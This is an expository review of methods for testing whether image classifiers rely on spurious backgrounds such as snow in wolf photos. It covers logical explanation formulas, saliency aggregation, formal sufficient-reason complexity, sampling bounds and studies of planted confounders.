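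However, the shortest formula can miss a spurious background. In this example it doesn't mention snow, although snow alone was enough for six of the ten wolves. The greedy program can leave snow out too. If "muzzle ∧ ears" also covered images 6 and 7, the program would pick it first, then "muzzle ∧ tail", and stop. The sets found for each image would still include snow, so a tester should check those as well as the formula.

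### Reading the formula for bedrooms

Vasu and colleagues print the six clauses that each cover at least 3% of the bedrooms in their data. The formula joins these clauses with "or".

| Clauses with a bed | Clauses without a bed |
|---|---|
| bed (26%) | wall ∧ background (7%) |
| wall ∧ bed (25%) | wall ∧ sofa (5%) |
| wall ∧ floor ∧ bed (3%) | wall (4%) |

In ordinary logic, this simplifies to "bed or wall", which is true of almost any room. Vasu and colleagues warn against reading it that way. The clause "wall" means that in 4% of the bedroom pictures, the wall alone kept 95% of the score. The clause "wall ∧ bed" covers pictures in which neither the wall nor the bed was enough by itself.

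The formula doesn't show how the pictures where the wall was enough differed from the others. Perhaps they had unusual wallpaper, or the blurred shape of a bed was still visible. Each clause held under some condition like this, and joining the clauses drops the condition. Similarly, "snow (60%)" could mean that snow is enough for distant wolves but not for close-ups. Someone would have to go back to the six photographs to find out.

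"Background" is also a broad label. The clause "wall ∧ background" covers 7% of the bedrooms but doesn't show what was in that background. A tester who suspects snow needs snow to have its own name and outline. In *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, Rathore and Tadepalli (2025) wrote rules about how parts relate, such as "head above body", and removed those involving the background because they considered them uninformative. The rules then covered fewer images. This suggests the classifier's score sometimes depended on keeping the background visible, which a test for spurious features should report.

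### Fidelity and coverage

Vasu and colleagues tested the method on two networks, VGG-19 and the vision transformer ViT-B. They used the ten largest classes of ADE20K, a collection of scenes with labelled objects, and Pascal-Parts, which labels the parts of objects. Both networks classified about 90% of the validation images correctly.

Two measures compare the explanations with the network. The share of the original score that remains when only one set is visible should be high, and the share that remains when the program hides all objects named in the sets should be low.

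| Data and network | Score left with one set visible | Score left with all sets hidden | Accuracy of the ordered list |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K, VGG-19 | 0.992 ± 0.090 | 0.113 ± 0.297 | 73.5% |
| ADE20K, ViT-B | 1.029 ± 0.173 | 0.314 ± 0.378 | 75.7% |
| Pascal-Parts, VGG-19 | 0.961 ± 0.054 | 0.219 ± 0.201 | 50.3% |
| Pascal-Parts, ViT-B | 0.955 ± 0.041 | 0.339 ± 0.350 | 53.5% |

The scores with one set visible are high because the search keeps only sets that reach 95%. The scores with all sets hidden are more informative. For VGG-19 on ADE20K, an average of 11% of the score remains, with a standard deviation almost three times as large. The figures would be about the same if one picture in ten kept its whole score and the other nine lost everything. When a picture keeps its score, the explanation is incomplete. Even a low score can be misleading, because hiding the objects from several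 sets may hide most of the picture.

Coverage measures how well the formulas apply to new images. By design, a formula covers all the images used to build it. For the two classes that Vasu and colleagues plotted, "street" and "bedroom", coverage levelled off at about 85% of the validation images with only 20 clauses.

An earlier version of the method, from *Beyond Local Explanations* (Vasu, Rathore and Tadepalli, 2025), covered 99.3% of the test images in a collection of cars. But the cars had only 9 part names, compared with 150 object names in ADE20K, which makes a new image more likely to have a set that is already in the formula. Individual clauses can generalize poorly. For kitchens, the clause "background, cabinet and wall" covered 15% of the training images and 3% of the test images.

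Rare images are easy to lose at every stage. Vasu and colleagues excluded ADE20K classes with fewer than 15 images. The printed clauses for bedrooms add up to 70%, so the explanations for at least 30% of the bedrooms are not shown. If a classifier relied on snow for 2% of its wolves, a formula printed with the same cut-off would omit the snow clause.

### When one clause fits several classes

The program builds each class's formula without looking at images from other classes, so the same clause can appear in several formulas. In an illustration from Vasu and colleagues, "wall ∧ floor" is a clause for both living rooms and dining rooms. The two formulas don't contradict each other, because the wall and floor preserved the "living room" score on some living-room pictures and the "dining room" score on some dining-room pictures. A picture with a wall and a floor therefore satisfies both formulas.

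To remove the ambiguity, Vasu and colleagues also build an ordered list of clauses, each naming a class. The first clause that fits an image determines its class. At each step, the program chooses the clause that makes the fewest mistakes on the images not yet covered, and breaks ties by the number of images covered. The last entry assigns the most common class to all remaining images. If some ordering of the available clauses classifies all the images correctly, the program is guaranteed to find one that does.

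The list can give a strange impression of the background, though. Suppose "snow" is also a smallest set for two pictures labelled "husky". As a clause for wolves it now makes two mistakes, so the program puts the two muzzle clauses first. They cover all ten wolves, and only the huskies are left:

1. muzzle ∧ ears → wolf
2. muzzle ∧ tail → wolf
3. snow → husky

A reader would probably conclude that the classifier associates snow with huskies, although snow alone was enough for six wolves and only two huskies.

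The lists gave the same label as the network for about 75% of validation images in ADE20K and 50% in Pascal-Parts. Vasu and colleagues say the best ADE20K result explains about 85% of the network's behaviour, apparently dividing the list's 75.7% accuracy by the network's own 90%. But they define the list's accuracy as agreement with the network's decisions, so there is no reason to divide by 90%, and the list fails to match the network on about a quarter of the images.

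### GLARE: asking a database in plain English

A formula with many clauses is hard to read, and most people have a particular question in mind. One example from Vasu and Mangannavar (2026), in *GLARE*, is whether a model relies on background snow to classify wolves. Their system stores the explanations for single images in a database and uses a language model to translate the question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. If the table had one row for each object in an image's explanations, the query might be

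    SELECT 100.0 * COUNT(DISTINCT image) /
      (SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT image) FROM explanations
       WHERE class = 'wolf')
    FROM explanations
    WHERE class = 'wolf' AND object = 'snow';

For the ten wolves above, the answer would be 60.

Vasu and Mangannavar trained the language model, a version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, on 50,000 artificial pairs of questions and queries. They generated the pairs from 24 templates for questions such as what percentage of a class's images contain a certain object, or which objects distinguish two classes. The table shows how often the model's query returned the right result.

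| Questions | Right result |
|---|---|
| New questions about ADE20K | 95.2% |
| Questions about Pascal VOC, with different object names | 89.6% |
| ADE20K questions with spelling errors | 79.6% |
| Unfamiliar phrasings | 45.1% |
| Questions that need unfamiliar kinds of SQL | 19.5% |

A result counts as right if it matches the result of a reference query on the same database, so these figures measure only how well the system translates questions. The researchers built the Pascal VOC database from the collection's human annotations, so it contained no explanations of a classifier.

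Whether the answer is true of the classifier depends on the stored explanations. For ADE20K, these came from applying the method of Vasu and colleagues to VGG-19. Their fidelity figures, given earlier, were 0.992 ± 0.090 and 0.113 ± 0.297. A correctly translated question can therefore still get a wrong answer, for instance if the search never found the set {snow}.

Wrong translations may be hard to notice. On the 300 questions with unfamiliar phrasing or SQL, 99.3% of the queries ran but only 35% returned the right result. When the model couldn't express a question, it tended to use the closest template it knew. The system then puts the result into a fluent sentence, so the user may get a clear answer to a question they didn't ask. Showing the SQL next to the answer would help users who can read SQL notice these errors.

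The correct answer of 60% doesn't settle what "relies on" means. It counts the wolves for which some set includes snow, but each of those six wolves also has a set without snow. By Darwiche and Hirth's theorem, a decision is biased only if every sufficient reason contains a protected feature. A question closer to that condition is how many wolves have snow in *every* stored set, and the answer is zero. This answer depends on how complete the search was, since one missed set could change it.

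### Averages instead of formulas

Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, combine saliency maps instead of sets. A segmentation program outlines named parts of each image, such as "mane" or "watermark". For a segment with Z pixels, the table lists the average saliency

ā = (1/Z) Σ A(p)

where A(p) is the saliency of pixel p and the sum runs over the segment. Averaging these values again over many images ranks the segments for a class.

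They tried this on photographs of six activities that nearly always appear in the same setting in the training data, such as climbing on rock walls. For three activities, they compared a network trained on these photographs with one whose training data included some other settings. The person ranked higher in the less biased network for all three activities, and the ratings of rock and water generally fell. But the person came first in only one of the six rankings, so both networks probably relied heavily on the setting.

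In another experiment, Hinns and Martens added watermarks to some of the zebra pictures in a collection of zebras and horses. The watermark ranked high in the table once 15% of the zebra training pictures had one, while accuracy changed little until the share passed 25%, so the table gave an earlier warning. However, every picture they examined had a watermark, and "watermark" was one of the twelve names the segmentation program looked for, so the experiment doesn't show whether the table would reveal a watermark that is rare in the examined pictures or that nobody suspects.

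When a segment is rare, the result depends on the kind of average. The "relative" average uses only images that contain the segment, while the "absolute" average uses all images and counts the segment as zero where it is absent. In one table by Hinns and Martens, the relative averages were 0.0135 for the watermark and 0.0013 for hooves. If the watermark appeared in only 5 of 100 images and hooves appeared in all of them, the absolute averages would be 0.0007 for the watermark and 0.0013 for hooves. Hinns and Martens acknowledge that absolute averages can hide rare cases, and they also report the relative averages and the number of images.

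Averaging over pixels also puts large backgrounds at a disadvantage. If snow fills 60% of a picture with an average saliency of 0.002, and the muzzle fills 5% with an average of 0.010, the muzzle ranks first even though the snow's total saliency is more than twice as large. The tables also store totals, which are worth checking when the suspected feature is part of the background.

Zhao, Chen and Xu (2026), in *FocaLogic*, again use smallest sets of image regions, but average the fraction of their area that lies on the object. This average was 0.72 for an ordinary ResNet18 and 0.18 for one trained on ten classes, three of which had deliberately biased computer-generated pictures, though accuracy fell only from 83% to 70%. A single number like this is a useful warning, but it doesn't show which part of the background to investigate.

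### Rules made from hidden units

The formulas and saliency tables above describe images by objects or segments that already have names. Geng, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interpretable Logic Rules from Deep Vision Models*, start from the neurons that feed the network's last layer, and ask people to name them afterwards. Each neuron gets a threshold and counts as "on" above it. If the images of a class show the patterns "1 and 2 on", "1 and 3 on" and "2 and 3 on", the class rule is

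(p₁ ∧ p₂) ∨ (p₁ ∧ p₃) ∨ (p₂ ∧ p₃)

Exact rules of this kind fitted new images poorly, so Geng and colleagues instead choose the class in which an image's active neurons are most common. Across four networks, this choice matched the network's own label for 62% to 72% of the images.

The rules are also very long. In the Swin transformer, a class involved an average of 1,227 of the 1,460 neuron predicates in use. A class that includes 84% of the predicates will fit many images that don't belong to it, so the reported 89% coverage for this network is less impressive than it sounds.

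To find out what a neuron responds to, the researchers cover part of an image with random noise and check whether the neuron turns off. Then they show only that part and check whether the neuron turns on again. Annotators compare such parts across several images and name what the parts have in common. This could reveal a background nobody suspected. But one neuron responded to both foxes' ears and church tops, and annotators might call a neuron "paws" when it responds to the snow around them.

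Rules learned from hidden units can also include the absence of an object, which the formulas of Vasu and colleagues cannot. Padalkar and Gupta (2025), in *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, train a transformer with an added layer in which only a few units are active per image, and learn rules from those units. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives an example of such a rule, which labels an image a bathroom if the model detects no refrigerator, stove or kitchen island. A classifier might similarly output "wolf" whenever it finds no grass or carpet. Revealing objects in a blurred wolf picture would never put grass in a clause, because the picture contains no grass.

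The rules on the list run from top to bottom, so the bathroom rule applies only to images that no earlier rule has classified. On its own, it would also label a forest "bathroom".

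## Does a global or a local check prove more, and at what cost?

A single photograph can prove that a classifier depends on the background, if changing only the background changes the label. Proving independence requires showing that every pair of possible inputs that differ only in the background gets the same label, and there are usually far too many pairs to test one by one.

Independence can also be stated in terms of sufficient reasons. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, define a global sufficient reason as a set R of features that guarantees the label of every input:

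∀x ∀z ( z agrees with x on R → f(z) = f(x) )

In this definition, R may contain unnecessary features. If R consists of all features except the background, the formula is true exactly when the classifier ignores the background.

### Forty wolves and forty huskies

The choice of images can matter more than their number. In the earlier 80-image dataset, the 40 wolves have long muzzles and no collars, so removing the snow behind them changes none of the toy classifier's labels. Testing more wolves like these would give the same result. The 40 huskies have short muzzles and collars, so adding snow behind them changes every label, and any one of them is enough to show that the classifier relies on the background.

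This is awkward, because someone who suspects that a classifier recognises wolves by the snow would probably start with the wolves.

In both global and local checks, a changed label proves that the classifier depends on the background, provided the altered input is valid. The two checks prove different things when no label changes.

| Check | What it proves if no label changes |
|---|---|
| One image on a few chosen backgrounds | The label survives those backgrounds |
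| One image on every allowed background, using a solver | This decision is unbiased |
| Every image in a dataset on every allowed background | None of these decisions is biased |
| Every input in a region, using a solver | The classifier ignores the background within the region |

### What local results imply about the whole classifier

Local results still limit the global answer. Bassan and colleagues prove that a global sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every contrastive reason of every input. If it shared none, changing the features in the contrastive reason could change the label while the features in the global reason stayed fixed, which a global sufficient reason rules out by definition.

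A hitting set shares at least one member with every set in a collection. In their example, the contrastive reasons are {1, 2}, {2, 3, 4} and {4, 5, 6}. No single feature appears in all three, but {2, 4} hits each one, so they give it as the smallest global sufficient reason.

The same calculation on the toy classifier shows why the wolves were uninformative. Their contrastive reasons are {S, M} and {S, C}. The set {M, C} shares a feature with each, so the wolves are compatible with a classifier that ignores snow. The huskies have the contrastive reasons {S} and {M, C}, and {S} rules out such a classifier. A global sufficient reason must therefore contain snow and either the muzzle or the collar. Another input, a long-muzzled animal without a collar on grass, has the contrastive reasons {M} and {C}, so the global reason must contain all three features.

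The example with six features shows how hitting sets work, but no classifier could have exactly those contrastive reasons if every combination of features is possible. The sets {1, 4}, {2, 5} and {2, 6} also hit all three reasons, but the same paper proves that a classifier has only one minimal global sufficient reason. Suppose that changing features 1 and 2 together alters a label. If they are changed one at a time, the label must switch at one of the two steps, so changing a single feature is enough for some input. A complete collection of contrastive reasons therefore always includes sets with only one feature.

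The minimal global sufficient reason therefore contains exactly those features that can each change the label of at least one input on their own. Every other feature is redundant for every input.

A single input can have a huge number of minimal sufficient reasons. Bassan and colleagues describe a classifier that outputs 1 if at least half of its n features are present. If n is 20 and an input has every feature, any 10 features form a minimal sufficient reason, so the input has 184,756 of them. The classifier as a whole has only one minimal sufficient reason, which contains all 20 features.

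That reason is unique but may not be very informative. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, point out that a global sufficient reason often includes nearly every feature, because it must include any feature that matters for even one strange input. By this standard, almost any real network would count as depending on the background.

### How hard each query is

Bassan, Amir and Katz worked out how hard five queries are to answer for three kinds of model, for one input and for all inputs. The models are linear classifiers (the perceptrons mentioned earlier), a generalisation of decision trees, and neural networks, all with yes/no features. A feature is necessary for a label if it is in every sufficient reason, and redundant if it is in no minimal sufficient reason. It is globally necessary if it is necessary for every input, and globally redundant if it is redundant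 for every input.

In the table, "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. The other entries are classes of problems that no known method solves fast in every case. A "yes" answer to an NP problem has a proof that is quick to check, as does a "no" answer to a coNP problem, where the proof might be a counterexample. Σ₂ and Π₂ problems would probably remain hard even with a solver that answered every NP question instantly. #P problems, which involve counting, are probably harder still.

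| Query | Linear, one input | Linear, all inputs | Tree, one input | Tree, all inputs | Network, one input | Network, all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set sufficient? | fast | coNP | fast | fast | coNP | coNP |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most k features? | fast | coNP | NP | fast | Σ₂ | coNP |
| Is this feature necessary? | fast | fast | fast | fast | fast | coNP |
| Is this feature redundant? | coNP | coNP | coNP | fast | Π₂ | coNP |
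| What share of completions keeps the label? | #P | #P | fast | fast | #P | #P |

Surprisingly, a query about all inputs can be easier than the same query about one input. To find a smallest sufficient set of features for one image, a program must deal with exponentially many candidate sets, and for a neural network, checking even one of them is coNP-complete. For all inputs together, there is only one minimal sufficient set, so a program can find it by going through the features once, in any order, and dropping each one if the remaining features are still sufficient. With 18 features, this takes 18 solver calls.

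For linear classifiers, the reverse is true. Suppose three features of the animal have weights 6, 10 and 15, snow has weight 1, and the classifier outputs "wolf" if the weights of the features present add up to at least 22. For an image with all four features, a program can fix the features one at a time, largest weight first, until the remaining features can't change the label. Here the first two weights add up to 25, so fixing those two features is enough to guarantee "wolf".

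To find out whether snow ever matters, the program has to consider other inputs too. Snow can change the classification only if the animal's features add up to 21, which is possible because 6 + 15 = 21. If the threshold were 20, they would have to add up to 19. The possible totals are 0, 6, 10, 15, 16, 21, 25 and 31, which don't include 19, so snow would never matter. With 100 features, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Determining whether any combination adds up to a given total is the subset-sum problem, which Bassan and colleagues use to prove that the global queries are hard.

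Testing whether removing the snow changes one wolf's label takes only two runs of the network, but it finds no change. Testing whether snow appears in any minimal sufficient reason for that wolf's label would find {S}, which proves that the classifier is biased, by Darwiche and Hirth's theorem. For networks, that query is Π₂-complete. Searching all inputs for a pair that differs only in snow but gets different labels proves the same thing and is easier in the worst case.

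### Worst cases and ordinary cases

These results describe how running time grows for the hardest models of each kind. A particular network may be much easier. In the subset-sum example, a program could keep a list of the totals it can reach, which works well when the weights are small whole numbers, but the hard cases have weights with many digits.

Solving times for real networks vary just as much. The Con_spec calculations took seconds, while no verifier could prove or disprove the rule about two networks with only five inputs within an hour. So the complexity class alone doesn't reliably predict how long a check will take.

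A "fast" check can also take a long time to run, because a fixed power of a very large number is still very large. Arenas and colleagues found with FOIL that the difficulty depends on the combination of model and query, so the table doesn't show that global checks take less computation in general.

### Testing on a dataset or on the whole feature space

The choice between one input and all inputs is separate from the choice between a dataset and the whole feature space. A local explanation of one husky's label can still rest only on a dataset. A collar then seems to be enough for the label "husky" if every image with a collar in the dataset has that label.

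*Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui, 2024) studies sample-based explanations. Testing one against m images with n features takes a number of steps proportional to m × n, however complicated the classifier is. For the 26,000 images and 18 attributes of RIVAL10, that is about 468,000 comparisons, which a computer can do almost instantly. Over the whole feature space, the same test is coNP-complete.

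Checking only the images in a dataset takes less computation than checking every possible input, but it can give the wrong answer. On the 80 images, the toy classifier's label for a husky has three minimal reasons: {no snow}, {short muzzle} and {collar}. Over all eight possible inputs, it has two: {no snow, short muzzle} and {no snow, collar}. Both of these include the absence of snow, so the decision is biased, but judging by the 80 images alone, the muzzle or the collar would seem to be enough.

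Adding one husky in snow, with a short muzzle and a collar, corrects this. The toy classifier labels it "wolf", which rules out {short muzzle} and {collar} and leaves {no snow}.

If a program lists every set of features that is sufficient on a dataset, including sets with superfluous features, adding images can only remove sets from the list. Amgoud and colleagues also prove that the list always includes every set that is sufficient over the whole space, so its only errors are extra sets. A decision counts as unbiased if at least one sufficient set leaves out the background. The only possible error from using a dataset is therefore to count a biased decision as unbiased, which is the dangerous error in a test of the background.

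### Four properties that conflict

Extra reasons can also contradict each other. Amgoud and colleagues use a dataset of 101 zoo animals with 16 features, and assume a classifier that labels all of them correctly. "Gives milk" is enough to label the antelope a mammal, and "has feathers" is enough to label the crow a bird. No animal in the dataset has both features, but an animal that did would satisfy the explanations for both labels.

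In *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, Cooper and Amgoud (2024) use the platypus as an example. A classifier might label a mouse a mammal because it gives milk, and an eagle a non-mammal because it lays eggs, but a platypus does both, so it fits both explanations. A husky wearing a collar in snow is a similar case for the 80 images, where snow seems to be enough for "wolf" and a collar for "husky".

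Amgoud and colleagues list ten desirable properties of methods that explain labels from a sample. They prove that these four can't all hold:

- Feasibility: an explanation consists of features of the input that it explains.
- Success: every input gets at least one explanation.
- Irreducibility: no explanation contains a part that is superfluous on the sample.
- Coherence: explanations for different labels never fit the same possible input.

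The proof needs only three inputs with two yes/no features: (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0), each with a different label. The only irreducible explanation for (0, 1) is that the second feature is 1, and for (1, 0), that the first feature is 1. The input (1, 1) is not in the sample, but it fits both explanations, which are for different labels.

They recommend giving up irreducibility, since people affected by a decision need an explanation and it shouldn't be wrong. The resulting explanations can be large. Their "irrefutable" explanations are the ones that conflict with no other explanation, and the one they find for the antelope contains 14 of the 16 features.

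Their other solution is to fit a decision tree that gives the same outputs as the classifier on the whole sample, and explain the tree instead. The explanations are then short and consistent, such as "gives milk" for the antelope and "gives no milk and has feathers" for the crow. But the tree may classify other inputs differently. For the 80 images, a tree needs only one question, which could be about snow, muzzles or collars. If it were about muzzles, no explanation would include snow, even though the classifier depends on it.

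### Ruling out impossible inputs

The whole feature space includes combinations of feature values that never occur. One remedy is to state constraints between features and ignore every input that violates them, but Cooper and Amgoud show that this can create superfluous reasons.

Suppose a classifier uses only the muzzle and labels long-muzzled animals "wolf", and a constraint rules out snow behind short-muzzled animals. Every animal with snow behind it then has a long muzzle, so snow, {S}, is a sufficient reason for "wolf" even though the classifier doesn't use it. Cooper and Amgoud remove such reasons by comparing coverage, the set of possible inputs that a reason fits. A long muzzle, {M}, fits every input that {S} fits, and also long-muzzled animals without snow, so their method discards {S}.

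If snow and long muzzles always occur together, the two reasons have the same coverage, and one version of the method keeps one of them arbitrarily. The minimal global sufficient reason is no longer unique either, because {S} and {M} each predict every label on the inputs that remain.

Comparing coverage makes testing an explanation Π₂-complete instead of coNP-complete. On a dataset, testing remains feasible and takes a number of steps proportional to m² × n, but the explanations may again contradict each other. Cooper and Amgoud conclude that there is a trade-off between computation and coherence.

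For photographs, nobody can write down the constraints, so a second model has to recognise realistic inputs. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, add such a detector, π, to the definition of a sufficient reason:

∀z ( ( z agrees with x on R ∧ π(z) = 1 ) → f(z) = f(x) )

Their example is a decision tree that tells small images of 0 from images of 1. Without a detector to exclude images that aren't digits, a program can find a minimal sufficient reason quickly, but the reason may include pixels that matter only if the rest of the picture shows something else, such as a cat. Excluding such images may require a neural network as the detector, and the problem then becomes NP-hard, even though the classifier is a simple tree. They prove more generally that the difficulty of the detector dominates the total difficulty. Testing on a dataset of real photographs has the considerable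 advantage of not needing a detector.

### Measuring how often the background matters

A less strict approach measures how often fixing a set of features keeps the label the same. The relevance of a set K is the probability that f(z) = f(x), where z is a random input that agrees with x on K. Local relevance is this probability for one given x, and global relevance is its average over random x. The table shows both for the toy classifier, with all eight inputs equally likely.

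| Features held fixed | A wolf from the dataset | A husky from the dataset | Average over all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| muzzle and collar | 100% | 50% | 62.5% |
| snow | 100% | 75% | 81.25% |
| snow and muzzle | 100% | 100% | 87.5% |
| snow, muzzle and collar | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the classifier ignored snow, the average in the first row would be 100%. Instead, snow alone has a higher global relevance than the muzzle and the collar together. The wolf's column would again not show this.

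These figures depend on how common each input is. If nine in ten animals had a long muzzle and no collar, and snow were still present half the time, the average in the first row would be 95%. The classifier would be the same, and it would still be wrong to say that it ignores snow.

Another advantage of global relevance is that it never falls when more features are held fixed, as Bassan and colleagues prove in their 2026 paper. Local relevance can fall, as it does for an animal on grass with a long muzzle and a collar, which the toy classifier labels "husky". With nothing held fixed, a random input gets the same label 37.5% of the time. With the muzzle held fixed, this falls to 25%, because long muzzles favour "wolf". Because the global average never falls in this way, a program can remove features one at a time until the average would drop below a chosen level, and the remaining set is sure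 to be minimal.

On a fixed dataset, this takes polynomial time for any model that makes predictions in polynomial time. For neural networks, finding a minimal set for a single input remains NP-hard even on a fixed dataset. If the guarantee is relaxed, the minimal set may not be unique. At a level of 85%, for example, {snow, muzzle} and {snow, collar} are both minimal for the toy classifier.

### Finding the most relevant features

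In *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, Koriche and Bounia (2026) object that a dataset covers only a tiny part of a large feature space and may miss interactions between features. Their method looks for the k features with the highest global relevance over the whole space, and tests the classifier on inputs it selects.

The method uses a formula for relevance. Let the output be +1 for "wolf" and −1 for "husky", average it over the free features for each setting of K, and let W be the mean of the squares of these averages. If the features are independent, then

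relevance(K) = (1 + W) / 2

For the muzzle and the collar, the averages are 1, 0, 0 and 0. So W is 0.25 and the relevance is 62.5%, as in the table.

The main comparison is with a greedy search that adds one feature at a time. This search can fail when features help only in combination, as the time and the city name did in Soilis's second stamp experiment. On artificial classifiers with such a hidden combination, the new method found the best set in all 130 runs. The greedy search found it in 7 of the 120 runs where the combination had at least two features.

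The difference was smaller for ordinary networks trained on nine tables of data with 8 to 20 features. The new method found the best set in 246 of 270 runs, and the greedy search in 211. With five features to select, the new method took between 4 and 41 minutes on the five datasets for which the main text gives times, while the greedy search took a fraction of a second. With around 60 features, the new method took several hours. The formal guarantee in these experiments was only that the relevance would be within 35 percentage points of the best possible, although the largest gap observed on the nine tables was 0.4 points.

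The method assumes that features vary independently, which is clearly false for snow and wolves in most photo collections. The assumption partly helps in detecting dependence, because it separates the effect of the snow from that of the muzzle. But the resulting percentage doesn't describe how often the classifier would fail on real photographs. Someone would also have to produce a picture for each combination of properties being tested.

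### Counting instead of sampling

Estimates from samples can be far too optimistic. In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues tested Anchors, which reports how often inputs that fit its explanations keep the label. They used small networks whose weights and neurons take only two values, so they could translate each network into a logical formula. A solver then approximately counted how many inputs fit an explanation and how many of those got the predicted label.

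Researchers used a solver to check how often explanations from Anchors held for 300 predictions on each of three datasets, about income, loans and reoffending. Anchors had estimated about 99%. The solver's figures were mostly lower, and the average difference was 34 percentage points for income, 13 for loans and 25 for reoffending. When the researchers counted only inputs that differed from the original in at most half of the features outside the explanation, the average differences were 20, 8 and 21 points.

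Some of the gap may arise because the solver weights every combination of features equally, while Anchors samples inputs that resemble the data. The counts are therefore strong evidence that the explanations fail on many possible inputs, but weaker evidence about typical ones. Narodytska and colleagues also note that their method needs a formula for the set of valid inputs, which may not be available for images.

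### What 700 unaffected photographs prove

For photographs, then, random sampling is often the only practical option, and it does support a precise statement. Suppose a tester draws 700 photographs at random, gives each a new background drawn at random from a collection, and finds that no label changes. If the true rate of changes is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)⁷⁰⁰. Setting it equal to 5% gives

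p = 1 − 0.05^(1/700) ≈ 0.0043

The tester can say with 95% confidence that the background swap changes fewer than about 0.43% of labels. This means that if the true rate were higher, a test would find no changes less than 5% of the time. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of photographs, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 photographs with no label changes.

The test needs only two runs of the classifier per photograph and works for a network of any size. But a rate of 0.43% would still mean 4,300 changed labels in a million photographs. The test can also easily miss rare cases. If the background mattered for only one photograph in 500, a sample of 700 would contain no such photograph about a quarter of the time.

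The bound also applies only to photographs and backgrounds from the same sources as the sample. If all 700 photographs showed wolves like the 40 in the dataset, the toy classifier would pass and then fail on all the huskies. The draws must be independent too. Seven hundred frames from one camera in a forest may show the same few animals against the same trees, and the calculation would then greatly overstate how much the tester has learned.

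## Which confounders do the checks miss, and when do they raise false alarms?

A query can only test properties in its vocabulary. Suppose a classifier outputs "wolf" if a photograph carries a certain agency's watermark, or if the animal has a long muzzle and no collar. If the vocabulary contains only snow, muzzle and collar, every query about snow will correctly show that the label doesn't depend on it. The tester may then conclude that the classifier is sound, even though it relies on the watermark.

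A labelled table could still contain a hint, in the form of two photographs with the same named properties but different labels:

∃x ∃y ( x and y agree on every named property ∧ f(x) ≠ f(y) )

A witness pair proves that the classifier responds to something outside the vocabulary, but that could be the shape of the ears rather than a watermark. With only three properties in the vocabulary, almost any useful classifier would have such a pair. Checks on pixels don't require naming the confounder, because a solver can vary everything outside the animal, including a watermark. However, the solver can also fill the background with noise or paint a wolf there, which can raise false alarms, and these checks would miss a watermark printed across the animal.

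### Searching for a planted feature

Saliency maps seem to avoid the need to name a confounder beforehand, since a person can look at whatever a map highlights. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this on X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the images, using each feature in one class only.

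To test whether a network had learned a planted feature, they added the feature to images that the network had assigned to other classes, and measured what share it then reassigned to the feature's class. They called a network "spurious" if the share was above 85%, and "normal" if it was below 10% for every planted feature. This is the dependence query again, with the share of witnesses as the score, so they knew which planted features each network relied on before looking at any explanation.

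When an image contained the tag, the maps for spurious networks highlighted it, but so did the maps for normal networks. The table shows how closely the maps for tagged dog pictures resembled an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The researchers treat values above 0.75 as high similarity.

| Type of map | Network that relies on the tag | Network that ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
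| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.88 | 0.81 |

With plain gradients, the network that ignores the tag looks slightly more suspicious than the one that relies on it. The methods did better on the hand X-rays, where the gaps were in the right direction and ranged from 0.09 to 0.21. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone who knew about it.

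In the user study, 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for deployment. When the classifier relied on a planted feature, participants who saw no explanations gave it a median rating of 4, whether or not the researchers had warned them about spurious features. Without a warning, the median was 3 in each of the three groups that saw explanations, which were saliency maps, influential training images, or scores for named concepts. With a warning, the median fell to 2 in the group that saw concept scores, which amounts to rejecting the classifier, and stayed at 3 in the other two groups.

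This does not necessarily conflict with the husky study, where LIME's explanations led more students to name snow. Snow is easy to see and suspect, and nearly half of the students had named it before seeing the explanations.

### Evidence that people overlook

A map could contain evidence of a spurious feature that a person fails to notice. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tested this by replacing the person with a second classifier, the detector. For each planted feature, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. The detector learned from explanations of 70 networks of each kind, then had to tell which of the remaining 60 relied on the feature, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

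The images showed simple computer-generated shapes, and the planted features were a small square, a stripe and random noise. The detector was right for 72% to 83% of the saliency maps on one collection and 99% to 100% on the other. On the second collection, it did almost as well with images that lacked the feature and belonged to a class never paired with it. The researchers saw nothing in these maps that would alert a person, although they didn't test this with people.

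They also criticise the similarity scores that Adebayo and colleagues used. In an artificial example, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure for known features, compared with 1.000 for ideal maps. The small differences in the table above are therefore hard to interpret, though they give little evidence that the maps are useful.

The detector had learned from 70 networks with exactly the planted feature it was meant to detect, although the paper's title refers to unknown spurious correlations. Finding an unsuspected watermark this way would first require training dozens of networks on watermarks. The experiment shows that the information exists, but it doesn't provide a method for finding a feature that nobody has thought of.

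*Feature salience* (2026) strengthens the doubts about saliency maps. It argues that the maps mainly respond to how much a structure stands out visually, whether or not it helps predict the class. Brain lesions often stand out in a scan, for instance, so a map that highlights one may be right by luck. The paper calls for re-evaluating earlier successes and for new tests in which the informative features blend into the background.

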